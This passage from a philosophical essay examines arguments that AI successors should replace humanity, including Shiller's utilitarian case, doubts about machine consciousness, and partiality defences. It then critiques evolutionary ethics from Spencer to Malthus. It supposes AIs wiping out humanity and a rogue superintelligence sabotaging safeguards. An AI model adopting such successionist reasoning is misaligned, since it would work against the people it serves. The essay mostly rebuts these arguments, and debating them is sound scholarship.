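3. Where we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and those that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
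5. Humanity could die out without much cost to people already alive.
6. So once such minds are possible, we should bring about human extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller rules out forcing this on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or through each generation being much smaller than the last. He claims that stepping aside would be the "good and decent" thing for the species to do, but not that refusing would be wrong, and he accepts that people may have a right to have human children.

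Shiller defends premise 3 by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain. He uses the example of climate change. A policy of burning more coal would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffered from it would owe their existence to it. They couldn't complain that it had made them worse off, yet the policy still seems wrong, and the reason must be that it brings about worse lives instead of better ones. Shiller thinks this gives us as much reason to raise future welfare as to avoid lowering it. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if benefits could never make up for harms, we could hardly do anything.

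The climate example supports a weaker claim than Shiller needs. It shows that if people will exist either way, we should prefer the happier ones. In the worked example, replacing ten humans with ten digital minds would raise the total only from 500 to 600. The other 59,400 comes from creating 990 additional minds. The climate example gives no reason to create them, because one can reject the coal policy without believing that we have any reason to add happy beings. McMahan similarly argues against Singer that choosing which person to create is different from choosing whether to create one. Parfit never inferred a duty to create people from his cases.

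Shiller considers the suggestion that we could use medicine to perfect humans instead of replacing them. He answers that starting afresh would probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. He also considers the suggestion that humans make the world more diverse. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than we do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

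The limits Shiller sets make his conclusion hard to carry out. If parents may have human children whenever they like, a small minority who want large families could keep humanity going indefinitely. Extinction would then require either unanimous agreement or some form of pressure, which could come from redirecting resources as Shiller proposes. If artificial beings took up the affordable land, parents would be free to have children only in a formal sense.

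### Would the successors feel anything?

Premise 1 may be false, because whatever replaces us might not be conscious. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts successors who make art and squabble over politics with an unconscious machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips. With luck, anything clever enough to replace us would be conscious. But only a few of the many ways of processing information might produce consciousness.

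Doubt about whether the digital minds are conscious gives humans little protection. If the probability that they are conscious is p, their expected total welfare is 60,000p, which exceeds the humans' 500 whenever p is above 1/120 (about 0.8%). A utilitarian who maximised expected welfare might therefore replace humanity with minds that were probably not conscious.

Such a utilitarian has a good reason to wait. If we might be able to find out which systems are conscious, waiting would give up only a small part of a very long future, whereas replacing humans by mistake with machines that feel nothing could lose all of its value. Shiller calls doubts about artificial minds reasonable, but points out that they leave the moral question open. Someone who objects to replacement only because the machines might feel nothing would have to stop objecting if the machines turned out to be conscious.

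Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), don't want humanity to end, but they propose having AI successors ready in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, and that a rogue superintelligence could sabotage the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might resist such a superintelligence. Erler answers that friendly AI strong enough to do that should also be able to save the humans.

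He still accepts that making no plans for the worst case would be irresponsible. He worries more that Lavazza and Vilaça allow for successors with no conscious experience. Such successors might inherit our memories and projects and, on some theories of personal identity, might even be us. Erler thinks few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they spent them writing brilliant novels that nobody would ever consciously read. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain has to share this worry, because a world of sleepwalkers would contain no welfare.

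The insurance policy is easier to accept than Shiller's proposal because it would take effect only if humans would otherwise have no successors. Even a small chance that the AI successors were conscious would then have some value. Erler concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça's argument is better read as a case for developing conscious AI.

### What would the living lose?

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who exists or will exist whatever we choose. Creating a thousand happy minds benefits nobody in that sense, since they wouldn't have missed anything if we hadn't created them. On these views premise 3 is false, and the 60,000 isn't counted.

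McMahan rejects such views because they also imply that we have no reason, apart from effects on others, not to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery. The views do little to support preserving humanity, either. If creating happy digital minds doesn't benefit those minds, creating happy humans doesn't benefit those humans, so the calculation leaves out future generations as well as machines and counts only the interests of people alive now.

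Humans have rights, which is enough to condemn a violent takeover. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. Even if the aliens were conscious and more advanced than us, we would be entitled to fight them, and nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Shiller rules out force, so he could agree with this.

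His claim that extinction would do living people little harm is easier to dispute. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live out your normal life but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers a world in which nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He thinks many people would lose heart, and work such as cancer research would seem pointless. If he is right, much of what we value in our own lives depends on strangers being born after we die.

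Shiller thinks that the last humans needn't despair, because they would have one another and their "artificial progeny" for company. This might be enough for some of them. A historian could hope that the machines would read her books, but a couple who longed for grandchildren might find no comfort in having artificial successors. Scheffler's cases leave no successors, so we can't infer from them how people would feel about successors they admired.

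Even a large loss would look small in the utilitarian calculation. If the last ten humans each lost 30 of their 50 points of welfare, the total loss would be 300 points, against a gain of more than 59,000. Many people believe that people may refuse to give up what makes their lives meaningful even when others would gain more. Resisting replacement on Scheffler's grounds requires this belief, which a utilitarian can't hold.

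The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason to resist replacement in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who loves an old college doesn't want it demolished for a slightly finer one. This is a direct answer to the picture of cups and drinks, because it means the cup matters too. It also bears on Shiller's claim that it is hard to find anything valuable in humans that successors could not replace. If Cohen is right, successors could have every good quality we have and still not replace us, because they would not be the thing we had reason to keep.

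Cohen didn't think this reason is always decisive, and a gain of 120 to one is much larger than the gain from having a slightly better college. Every human now alive will die anyway, so the thing to preserve must be humanity itself, with its languages, families and traditions. Shiller's few small communities would preserve the species, but only a small part of humanity in this sense.

### Taking our own side

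Singer's comparison of speciesism with racism challenges all of this. Shiller warns that attachment to our own species is the same sort of bias as favouring one's own race or sex. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for preferring humans to digital life.

Bernard Williams answered the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs and defends. Williams thought that humans matter more to us, and that "it's a human being" is a reason we already act on, for example when we rush to rescue someone from a fire. In his view, people who favour humans need not believe that humans matter more to the universe, because nothing matters to the universe. Singer would rather appeal to qualities such as self-awareness, but Williams asked why those qualities should count. If they count because we care about them,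 then being human should count too, because we also care about that. If they count because a world with more of them is simply better, that brings back the universe's point of view.

Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering. He thought anyone who really did so would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. Grau replies that no sane person who felt all that pain would be consoled by the pleasure. He may be right, but utilitarians can add up welfare without imagining an observer who feels it all at once.

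Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that removing us would improve the world. He suspected that philosophers like Singer would have to take the aliens' side. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, much as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to absorb them. Williams knew that such loyalty has often led to lies and violence. Having a loyalty also doesn't show that we ought to have it, and *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, raises the question of which group loyalties are acceptable.

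Savulescu asks us to suppose that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. We would probably not mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau answers that we would still think of them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. Grau's answer saves Williams's position but makes it less useful against AI successors. If silicon neighbours can count as human because of the life they share with us, some AIs might come to count too.

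In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery defends partiality more simply. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for cleverer, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She is stating a preference that she expects most people to share.

Panickssery says biology has hardwired the preference into her. One commenter replied that biology had also given him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to resist. The reply is fair, so the case for partiality has to depend on whether we still endorse the preference after thinking about it. Most people do endorse loving their own children more than other people's.

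Love for our own kind can justify favouring them, but not harming others for their sake. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter instead of a stranger's, but he may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, people may use their resources to raise human children instead of building digital minds. Minds that are never created have no claim on those resources and are not wronged. If we did create conscious AIs, preferring our own kind would not entitle us to mistreat them.

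Panickssery would accept humans slowly becoming something very different, provided each generation grew out of the last and endorsed the next. She compares this to chimpanzees evolving into humans. In her contrasting example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she too would want to build a worthy successor.

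Hendrycks expresses partiality as a formula. An agent should multiply each being's welfare, w, by how much of the agent's own "pattern" that being carries, c, and add up the results: S = Σ c·w. A person's pattern includes memories, values and relationships, and a community's includes its laws and shared history. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split its contribution to c. Utilitarians in effect set c at 1 for everyone.

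In the worked example, suppose the ten humans together carry the whole of their community's pattern. Their values of c add up to 1 and each has a welfare of 50, so S is 50. If they are replaced with 1,000 identical digital minds, each with a welfare of 60, that together carry a tenth of the pattern, S falls to 0.1 × 60 = 6. It would still be 6 if a million such minds shared that tenth. Hendrycks concludes that his theory prevents replacement. But if the digital minds carried nine-tenths of the pattern, S would be 54, and the formula would favour replacement. So it protects the humans only if their replacements carry too little of the community's pattern. The result also depends on whose pattern one starts with, and a community of AIs that applied the formula to their own pattern could justify keeping the resources for themselves.

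### Is the case for delaying AI really utilitarian?

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, want to slow AI development on apparently utilitarian grounds. They argue that the future could contain an astronomical number of happy lives, so even slightly reducing the risk of losing that future is worth more than getting new technology sooner. Since advanced AI might wipe out humanity, they think we should take the time to make it safe.

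Critics within the movement argue that this reasoning works for asteroids but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation, whereas AIs that wiped out humanity might fill the galaxy with a civilisation of their own. If those AIs had lives as good as ours, total wellbeing would be no smaller. People who still call this outcome a catastrophe for the future must do so because they care about humans in particular, which is not a utilitarian reason. The critics agree that it would be terrible for those who were killed. But people alive now also stand to gain from AI, such as from cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them, so concern for them could favour developing AI faster if the risk were low.

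The critics are right that "humans would be gone" and "nothing of value would be left" are different claims, and that people often confuse them. But there is a utilitarian case for delay that doesn't depend on favouring humans. Suppose an AI civilisation would last a billion years. Waiting ten years to build it would lose a hundred-millionth of its value. If the wait raised the chance that the AIs would be conscious and happy by one percentage point, the gain would be a million times the loss.

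The critics accept that such a case is possible but say its supporters have offered little evidence for it. They argue that we know so little about future AIs that their civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse. That seems too even-handed, because we know that humans can be conscious and happy but don't yet know this about any AI. On the other hand, conscious AIs would presumably look after their own welfare, as humans do, so much depends on whether they are conscious.

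People who want to delay AI can identify their reason by imagining that the delay has worked and everyone knows the successors would be conscious, kind and much happier than we are. A utilitarian would then have no reason to delay further, except for the sake of people already alive. Someone who still wanted humanity to continue would be relying on something like Cohen's conservatism or Panickssery's loyalty.

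## What natural selection does and does not show

Utilitarians who would replace humanity have to argue that its successors would be happier. People who appeal to natural selection often skip that step. They argue that whatever outcompetes us will have proved itself better than us, or that nobody is obliged to preserve the losers in a struggle for existence, but neither conclusion follows from biology.

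### How selection works

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Suppose beetles living on dark rock vary in colour, young beetles resemble their parents, and birds catch the pale ones more easily. Dark beetles will leave more young, so the next generation will be darker. If a beetle's colour depended only on what it ate as a grub, birds eating the pale ones would not change the colour of the next generation.

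A beetle's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave in a given environment. If a cow happens to step on a dark beetle before it breeds, that accident does not lower the beetle's fitness. On pale sand, the same beetle would be easy for predators to see, so its fitness would be low even though the beetle had not changed. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in past environments.

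Suppose a species reproduces without sex and comes in two equally common types, A and B. Each A leaves 1.0 surviving offspring on average and each B leaves 1.2, so mean fitness is 1.1. A hundred of each will leave 100 As and 120 Bs. The share of Bs rises from 50% to 54.5%, and mean fitness rises to (100 × 1.0 + 120 × 1.2) / 220, or about 1.109. After ten generations, 86% of the population are Bs and mean fitness is 1.172.

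Then the climate changes and the two fitness values swap. Mean fitness immediately drops to 1.028, and the Bs, now the less fit type, start to decline. The longer selection has favoured the Bs before the change, the lower the population's mean fitness is after it.

### Why fitness need not rise

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how much individuals differ, as the average squared distance from the mean. In the example each type is 0.1 away from the mean of 1.1, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for separate generations:

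rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

This gives 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009, the rise from 1.1 to 1.109. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the same formula and adds that Fisher was thinking of continuous growth, for which the rate of increase equals the variance.

According to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population's mean fitness changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is never negative. This holds only if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly and each type's fitness stays constant, so the theorem does not guarantee that populations always get fitter. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, cite the theorem in support of their view. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, splits the change in mean fitness into a part caused by some types becoming more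 common and a part caused by changes in each type's fitness. Only the first part equals the variance, and the second can be negative.

Suppose the As are short trees and the Bs are tall ones. Tall trees always leave 0.2 more offspring than short trees, but every tree does worse as tall trees spread and cast more shade. If p is the share of tall trees, let short trees have a fitness of 1.2 − 0.4p and tall trees 1.4 − 0.4p. When half the trees are tall, short trees have a fitness of 1.0 and tall trees 1.2, as before, so mean fitness is 1.1. A generation later, 54.5% are tall, which by itself would raise mean fitness by 0.009. But the extra shade lowers every tree's fitness by 0.018, so mean fitness falls to 1.091. Tall trees keep spreading until no short ones are left, when mean fitness is 1.0, compared with 1.2 when all the trees were short.

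Mean fitness cannot rise forever in any species. A population with a mean fitness of 1.1 would grow almost 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. Long before that, food or space would run short and mean fitness would fall back to about 1.

Fisher did not claim that his fundamental theorem describes populations climbing towards higher mean fitness. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes him complaining about a rival who read it that way, and saying that he had never written about mean fitness. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that he credited natural selection only with the change that would occur if the environment stayed constant.

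Mutation can also outweigh selection. Harris describes a model in which fitness falls away on every side of a peak and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. If two traits determine fitness, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

f × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where f is fitness at the top of the peak and ν is the square of the typical mutation distance divided by the square of the peak's width. Take a peak with a fitness of 2.0 that is only as wide as a typical mutation. The factor is 0.76, so a population there shrinks, because most offspring land on the slopes. On a peak with a fitness of only 1.2 but ten times as wide, the factor is 1.09. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

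### Does surviving show that something is better?

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Charles Darwin later adopted it as another name for natural selection. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's leading public defender, complained in an 1890 letter that the phrase had "done much harm" because many people took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest" (reproduced in Carr, 2020, *Huxley bites Spencer*).

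In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley imagined the northern hemisphere growing colder until only lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red survived. Those would then be the fittest organisms, but nobody would call the change an improvement.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, disputes the view that evolution from bacteria to people looks like progress and that selection rewards intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid killed three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small animals that burrowed or ate a varied diet did best, and no study of the survivors lists intelligence among the reasons. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates than other birds, but mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they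 have long pregnancies and small litters. Klotz adds that only general intelligence has led a species to threaten its own existence, for instance with nuclear weapons.

Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a single species against a whole lineage. The horseshoe crab species alive today are far younger than 450 million years, and our own lineage is as old as theirs. Klotz may also be wrong that only intelligent species endanger themselves. Some geologists think cyanobacteria set off an ice age that nearly froze the planet when they filled the air with oxygen. As Klotz concedes, no earlier species could have deflected an asteroid, so past extinctions tell us little about the prospects of a species that might be able to. The evidence leaves open whether intelligence helps a species last, so it doesn't support the claim that evolution has already shown that it does.

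Intelligence makes understanding, beauty and moral reasoning possible, so Klotz does not conclude that it is worthless even if it shortens a species' life. Measuring worth by survival would mean ranking horseshoe crabs above both humans and AI.

### Fit but useless

Fitness is also a poor guide to usefulness. In an elephant seal colony, a few large males father most of the pups, and most males die without breeding. The colony could produce just as many pups with far fewer males, yet about half the pups are male.

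Fisher explained why. Every pup has one father and one mother, so males as a group have as many offspring as females. If males became rarer than females, the average son would leave more offspring than the average daughter, and mothers who had more sons would have more grandchildren. Selection therefore pushes the numbers back towards equality, even though the colony does not need most of the males.

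Sometimes the fitter type destroys the group. A cancer cell outreproduces its neighbours and passes on the mutations that let it do so, until the body dies and the cancer dies too. The tumour is a counterexample to the argument that the winners of a competition must have been serving society.

### How selection favours cooperation and care

Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

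r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full sisters r is one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, because half of three is more than one. If she did the same for a cousin, with an r of one eighth, she would not.

Unrelated animals can gain from helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 unit of fitness and the receiver gains 3. An animal can then gain by helping only those who return favours, as long as the chance of another meeting is greater than one in three.

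Groups whose members cooperate may also outlast groups whose members don't. Huxley suggested in the Prolegomena he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894 that the tribe with the best order and the most loyal mutual support would survive. Biologists still argue about how often this happens, because a freeloader in a cooperative group does better than the members who cooperate.

People can also care for others without any benefit to their genes. Tenderness towards babies may have spread because the babies people met were mostly relatives, but someone who feels it can adopt an orphan from another continent. Care for people who will never repay it is therefore as natural as competition. But selection can also favour nepotism, and loyalty within a tribe often goes with cruelty to outsiders, so it would be wrong to call only kindness natural.

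### "Adapted" and "selected against"

A trait can be well adapted without being good. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their hosts from within. This adaptation serves the wasps well but harms the caterpillars. Adaptations can also persist after the conditions that favoured them have changed. A craving for sugar helped people when ripe fruit was scarce, but it harms many people now.

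"Selected against" means only that the carriers of a trait leave fewer offspring on average. It is not a judgment of their worth. Geneticists have found weak selection in Iceland against gene variants associated with longer schooling, because people who study longer tend to have fewer children. Nobody concludes from this that it would be acceptable to eliminate educated people.

Whether a trait is selected against also depends on what other people do. Before doctors began using insulin in 1922, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. Since then, many have grown up and had children of their own. Someone in 1921 could have mistaken the lack of an effective treatment for nature's rejection of these children.

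Huxley considered what it would mean to treat natural selection as a judgment of who should live. He imagined an administrator, as superior to people as people are to cattle, who ran a colony the way a gardener runs a garden. If the colony outgrew its land, a purely scientific administrator would remove the sick, the old, the weak and the surplus infants. Some of Huxley's contemporaries wanted governments to do this selecting. "The pigeons, in short, are to be their own Sir John Sebright", Huxley remarked, referring to a famous pigeon breeder.

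He answered that nobody could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out those who would make good citizens. He also thought that people who got used to thinking about removing the weak would lose the sympathy that holds society together. These are good reasons to distrust human selectors, but a sufficiently perceptive machine might judge the children correctly and need no sympathy to keep order. Anyone who objects to that machine has to argue that the children have a claim to live whether or not they turn out to be useful.

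### Spencer's case

Spencer thought that religious commands were losing their authority and hoped that science could supply rules to replace them. *The Data of Ethics* (1879) begins with ordinary uses of the word "good". We call a knife good if it cuts and an umbrella bad if it lets in the rain. He argues that we also judge conduct by how well it serves its ends, and that evolution has improved conduct in this respect. More evolved conduct is better at preserving a creature's own life and raising its young. In its highest form, it also helps others to do the same, which is fully possible only in a permanently peaceful society. Spencer opposed state relief for the poor, but the ideal in this book is peaceful cooperation.

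Spencer saw that conduct which prolongs life is good only if life is worth having. A pessimist who thought life was mostly suffering would have to condemn it. But he thought that pessimists and optimists agree on the test, which is whether life brings more pleasure than pain. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Conduct is good or bad according to whether its total effects are pleasant or painful.
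2. Creatures that enjoyed what harmed them and avoided what helped them died out, so surviving creatures mostly take pleasure in what keeps them alive.
3. Life therefore brings more pleasure than pain, or will do so as evolution continues.
4. More evolved conduct produces longer and fuller lives, for oneself and for others.
5. So more evolved conduct is better.

Spencer knew that drunkards enjoy what harms them. He answered that pleasure misleads people because they have not yet adapted to social life, and that it will stop misleading them once they have.

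Step 2 is plausible, but step 3 does not follow from it. Selection can attach pleasure to eating and pain to hunger without making the pleasure greater than the pain. Fear and hunger may keep a mouse alive just as well as enjoyment does. Most songbirds die in their first year, many from cold or starvation, and their species survive anyway.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume noticed that writers on morality would begin with claims about what is the case and then slip into claims about what ought to be, without explaining the change. The crudest argument from evolution does this:

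1. Natural selection removes the weak.
2. So we ought to remove the weak.

The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that we ought to do whatever natural selection does. Hardly anyone would accept that premise if it were stated openly, because it would also require us to spread malaria.

Logicians have found technical exceptions to Hume's rule. Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But someone can accept this conclusion without having any reason to shoot anyone.

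Huxley made a similar point about evolution. He thought that the moral sentiments had probably evolved, but so had the immoral ones: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing how people came to be kind and cruel gives us no new reason to prefer kindness. In his view, social progress means resisting the struggle for existence, and its aim should be "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He based this aim on a duty he thought everyone already accepts, to make life better where we can, rather than on biology.

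Several critics thought Huxley had separated morality from nature too sharply. A reviewer in The Spectator objected in May 1893 that evolution had produced moral obligation as much as it had shaped the falcon's beak. The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, replied that a gardener uses one part of nature to control another. He argued that because people live in societies, the fittest are those who fit social life, and ruthless people may be unfit for it.

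Huxley agreed that the gardener is part of nature, and he could accept most of what Dewey wrote. But a person can be well suited to a bad society, as a ruthless overseer was to a slave plantation. On Dewey's account, therefore, fitness is a guide to goodness only if we have some other way of telling which societies are good.

### Moore's open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore tried to show that nobody can close the gap by defining "good". If "good" just meant "more evolved", then "this is more evolved, but is it good?" would be as silly a question as "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" It is a sensible question, so the two expressions differ in meaning. Moore thought the same test would rule out any definition of goodness in terms of natural properties, such as being pleasant or desired.

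Moore's chapter on *Naturalistic Ethics* applies this to Spencer. Moore complains that Spencer argues at length that some conduct is more evolved, then announces that he has shown it to be morally better, without connecting the two. He acknowledges that Spencer elsewhere rests his case on pleasure, but doubts that Spencer does so consistently. If pleasure is all that matters, a few intensely happy lives could be better than a vast number barely worth living. For example, ten lives with a welfare of 50 contain more pleasure than a hundred with a welfare of 1. Yet Spencer writes as if more life were always better so long as it contains some surplus of pleasure.

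Moore also denied that evolution has a permanent direction. The results of natural selection depend on conditions, and in other conditions the same laws could lead to simpler organisms or to the extinction of humanity. Even if evolution has been progress so far, we can know that only by first deciding what is better. He accepted that biology can help by showing what we can achieve and how.

Many philosophers reject Moore's argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes the main objections. William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question, since someone who defines goodness as pleasure will deny that "is pleasure good?" is an open question. A correct definition may also not be obvious, so a question can feel open only because we haven't thought hard enough. Since the 1970s the most influential objection has been that two words can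 differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "Is water H2O?" was an open question until chemists discovered that it is. Perhaps "good" likewise refers to a natural property.

Moore's defenders reply that "water" refers to whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves, which turned out to be H2O, but "good" does not seem to refer to whatever plays a similar explanatory role. Philosophers have reached no consensus.

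Even if moral naturalists are right that goodness is a natural property, this gives little support to an appeal to evolution. The property might be welfare or the satisfaction of human needs, and an argument for either would not show that goodness is fitness. If goodness were fitness, the spread of a virus through a city would be good. An evolutionary moralist would have to argue that the two are identical and address such cases.

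### Ruse and Kitcher on what biology can add

The philosopher Michael Ruse developed an evolutionary ethics without Spencer's faith in progress. He and the biologist E. O. Wilson described ethics as an illusion "fobbed off on us by our genes" to make us cooperate. Ruse argues that we feel morality binds everyone because people who felt this cooperated more reliably than people who saw it as a matter of taste. If we had evolved differently, we would have felt bound by different rules. Darwin had already suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Ruse doesn't want anyone to give up morality, and he thinks we couldn't if we tried.

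Ruse's critics answer that explaining a belief does not show it is false, since evolution also explains why we believe in tigers, which exist. His defenders can reply that the explanation of our belief in tigers depends on there being tigers, whereas our moral beliefs can be explained by the benefits of having them, whether or not they are true. Even if this reply succeeds, it does not support the view that the fittest ought to prevail, because that view is itself a moral belief and the reply undermines all moral beliefs.

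In a 1993 essay, Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science and a severe critic of Wilson, distinguished four things biologists might hope to do for ethics. They could explain how people came to have moral beliefs, supply facts that lead to new conclusions when combined with moral principles we already accept, settle whether morality is objective, or give us new basic principles.

Kitcher accepted the first two ambitions and thought the others had so far failed. Overusing antibiotics, for example, selects for resistant bacteria. If we already believe we shouldn't needlessly endanger future patients, this gives us a reason to prescribe fewer antibiotics. The biology is essential to the argument, but it does not supply the concern for patients.

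In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argued that our ancestors could feel for one another but often failed to, and that they invented moral rules because these failures threatened the small groups they depended on. He thinks we make moral progress when our rules remedy such failures better, as when people extended sympathy to those they had enslaved. This is a much kinder evolutionary ethics than the one Huxley attacked, but it still assumes that we should care about the purpose for which people first made moral rules. Someone could accept Kitcher's history and ask why it should bind us now.

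### The missing premise

All these arguments need a moral premise to connect the facts about evolution with a conclusion about what is good or what we ought to do. A biological definition of "good" would also have to be defended as a moral premise. The main candidate premises support very different conclusions.

| Bridging premise | Who offered it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever direction evolution takes is the right one | Writers whom Moore criticised | In a colder climate, evolution could lead to a world of lichens |
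| More life, and more intense life, is better | The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau | By sheer quantity, bacteria do far better than people |
| More pleasure is better, and evolved conduct brings more of it | Spencer | Selection does not guarantee more pleasure than pain |
| The human gene pool ought to survive | E. O. Wilson | It is unclear why genes should matter more than people |
| Moral rules should go on remedying failures of sympathy | Kitcher | The original purpose of a practice may not bind us |

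The premise Wilson proposed in *On Human Nature* (1978) counts against letting machines replace us, since machines would not carry human genes. Kitcher thinks moral rules exist to remedy certain kinds of failure, and abandoning the weak is one of them, so his premise offers no support for doing it.

Someone who welcomes more intelligent successors could instead propose that intelligence is good for its own sake. Selection would then be irrelevant to the moral argument. We would have a reason to create more intelligence even where selection works against it, and if the premise is false, the fact that intelligent machines outcompeted us would give us no reason to welcome them. Even if the premise is true, its supporters would still have to show that we may sacrifice existing people to get more intelligence.

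## How the reasoning was used against groups of people

Writers applied arguments from usefulness and fitness to paupers, colonised peoples and disabled people long before anyone applied them to humanity as a whole. Some of these arguments had little effect, but others helped to justify laws and, in Germany, mass murder.

### Paupers at nature's feast

In 1803 about a million people in England and Wales, roughly one in nine, received poor relief from their parishes. Thomas Malthus, a clergyman and economist, wanted to phase it out. He believed that population tends to outgrow the food supply and that relief would encourage poor people to have children whom nobody could feed. The 1803 edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population* says that a man whose parents can't support him and whose labour society doesn't want has no right to any food: "At nature's mighty feast there is no vacant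 cover for him." Malthus warned that if some of the guests took pity on him and made room, others would crowd in until there was too little for everyone.

Malthus proposed that parishes should refuse relief to any child whose parents had married more than a year after the law changed. He thought parents who deserted such a child should answer for it, but added that an infant was of comparatively little value to society because others would soon take its place.

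The feast passage makes a claim to food depend on usefulness, but Malthus's underlying worry was about welfare, since he thought that promising food to everyone would end with more people starving. In an 1807 reply, reprinted in *The Collected Works of William Hazlitt* (1902), the essayist William Hazlitt blamed hunger on how people had divided land and wealth rather than on nature. By 1901 England and Wales had more than three times as many people as in 1801, and they ate better, which supports Hazlitt on this point.

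Collins writes in the blog post *Malthus and the feast* that Malthus left the feast out of later editions. But Malthus kept his proposal to end relief and still denied that anyone had a right to it. Parliament never went that far, and its 1834 law kept relief but tried to make able-bodied paupers enter a workhouse to get it.

### Spencer and Darwin on helping the weak

Spencer attacked poor relief on different grounds in *Social Statics* (1851), published eight years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He conceded that it seems hard to leave a sick labourer, or widows and orphans, to struggle for life or death. But he thought these hardships were "full of the highest beneficence" when considered together with the interests of all humanity. In his view, hardship taught people foresight and self-control, which their children would inherit, and removed those who could not adapt.

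About a million people were then on relief, and Spencer wanted the state to stop paying for it. But he approved of private charity, especially when it helped people support themselves, because he thought giving freely made the giver more sympathetic, whereas paying a compulsory rate only caused resentment.

Spencer's two positions are hard to reconcile. If the death of those who cannot adapt benefits humanity, a private gift that keeps them alive does as much harm as a public one. He could answer that a private giver can choose whom to help, and that growing sympathy is itself part of human progress. But then the sympathy must be worth more than the purging it prevents, which weakens his case that the purging is beneficent.

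Huxley replied to Spencer's politics in *Administrative Nihilism* (1871). Spencer had compared society to a living body, yet he wanted government to do little except stop people from harming one another. Huxley pointed out that the brain doesn't just stop muscles from interfering with one another but also directs their movements, so the comparison, if it proved anything, would support far more government than Spencer wanted.

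Darwin expressed a worry closer to Spencer's in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He observed that civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate against smallpox, which allows weak people to survive and have children. He thought nobody who had bred animals could doubt that this was very harmful to the human race.

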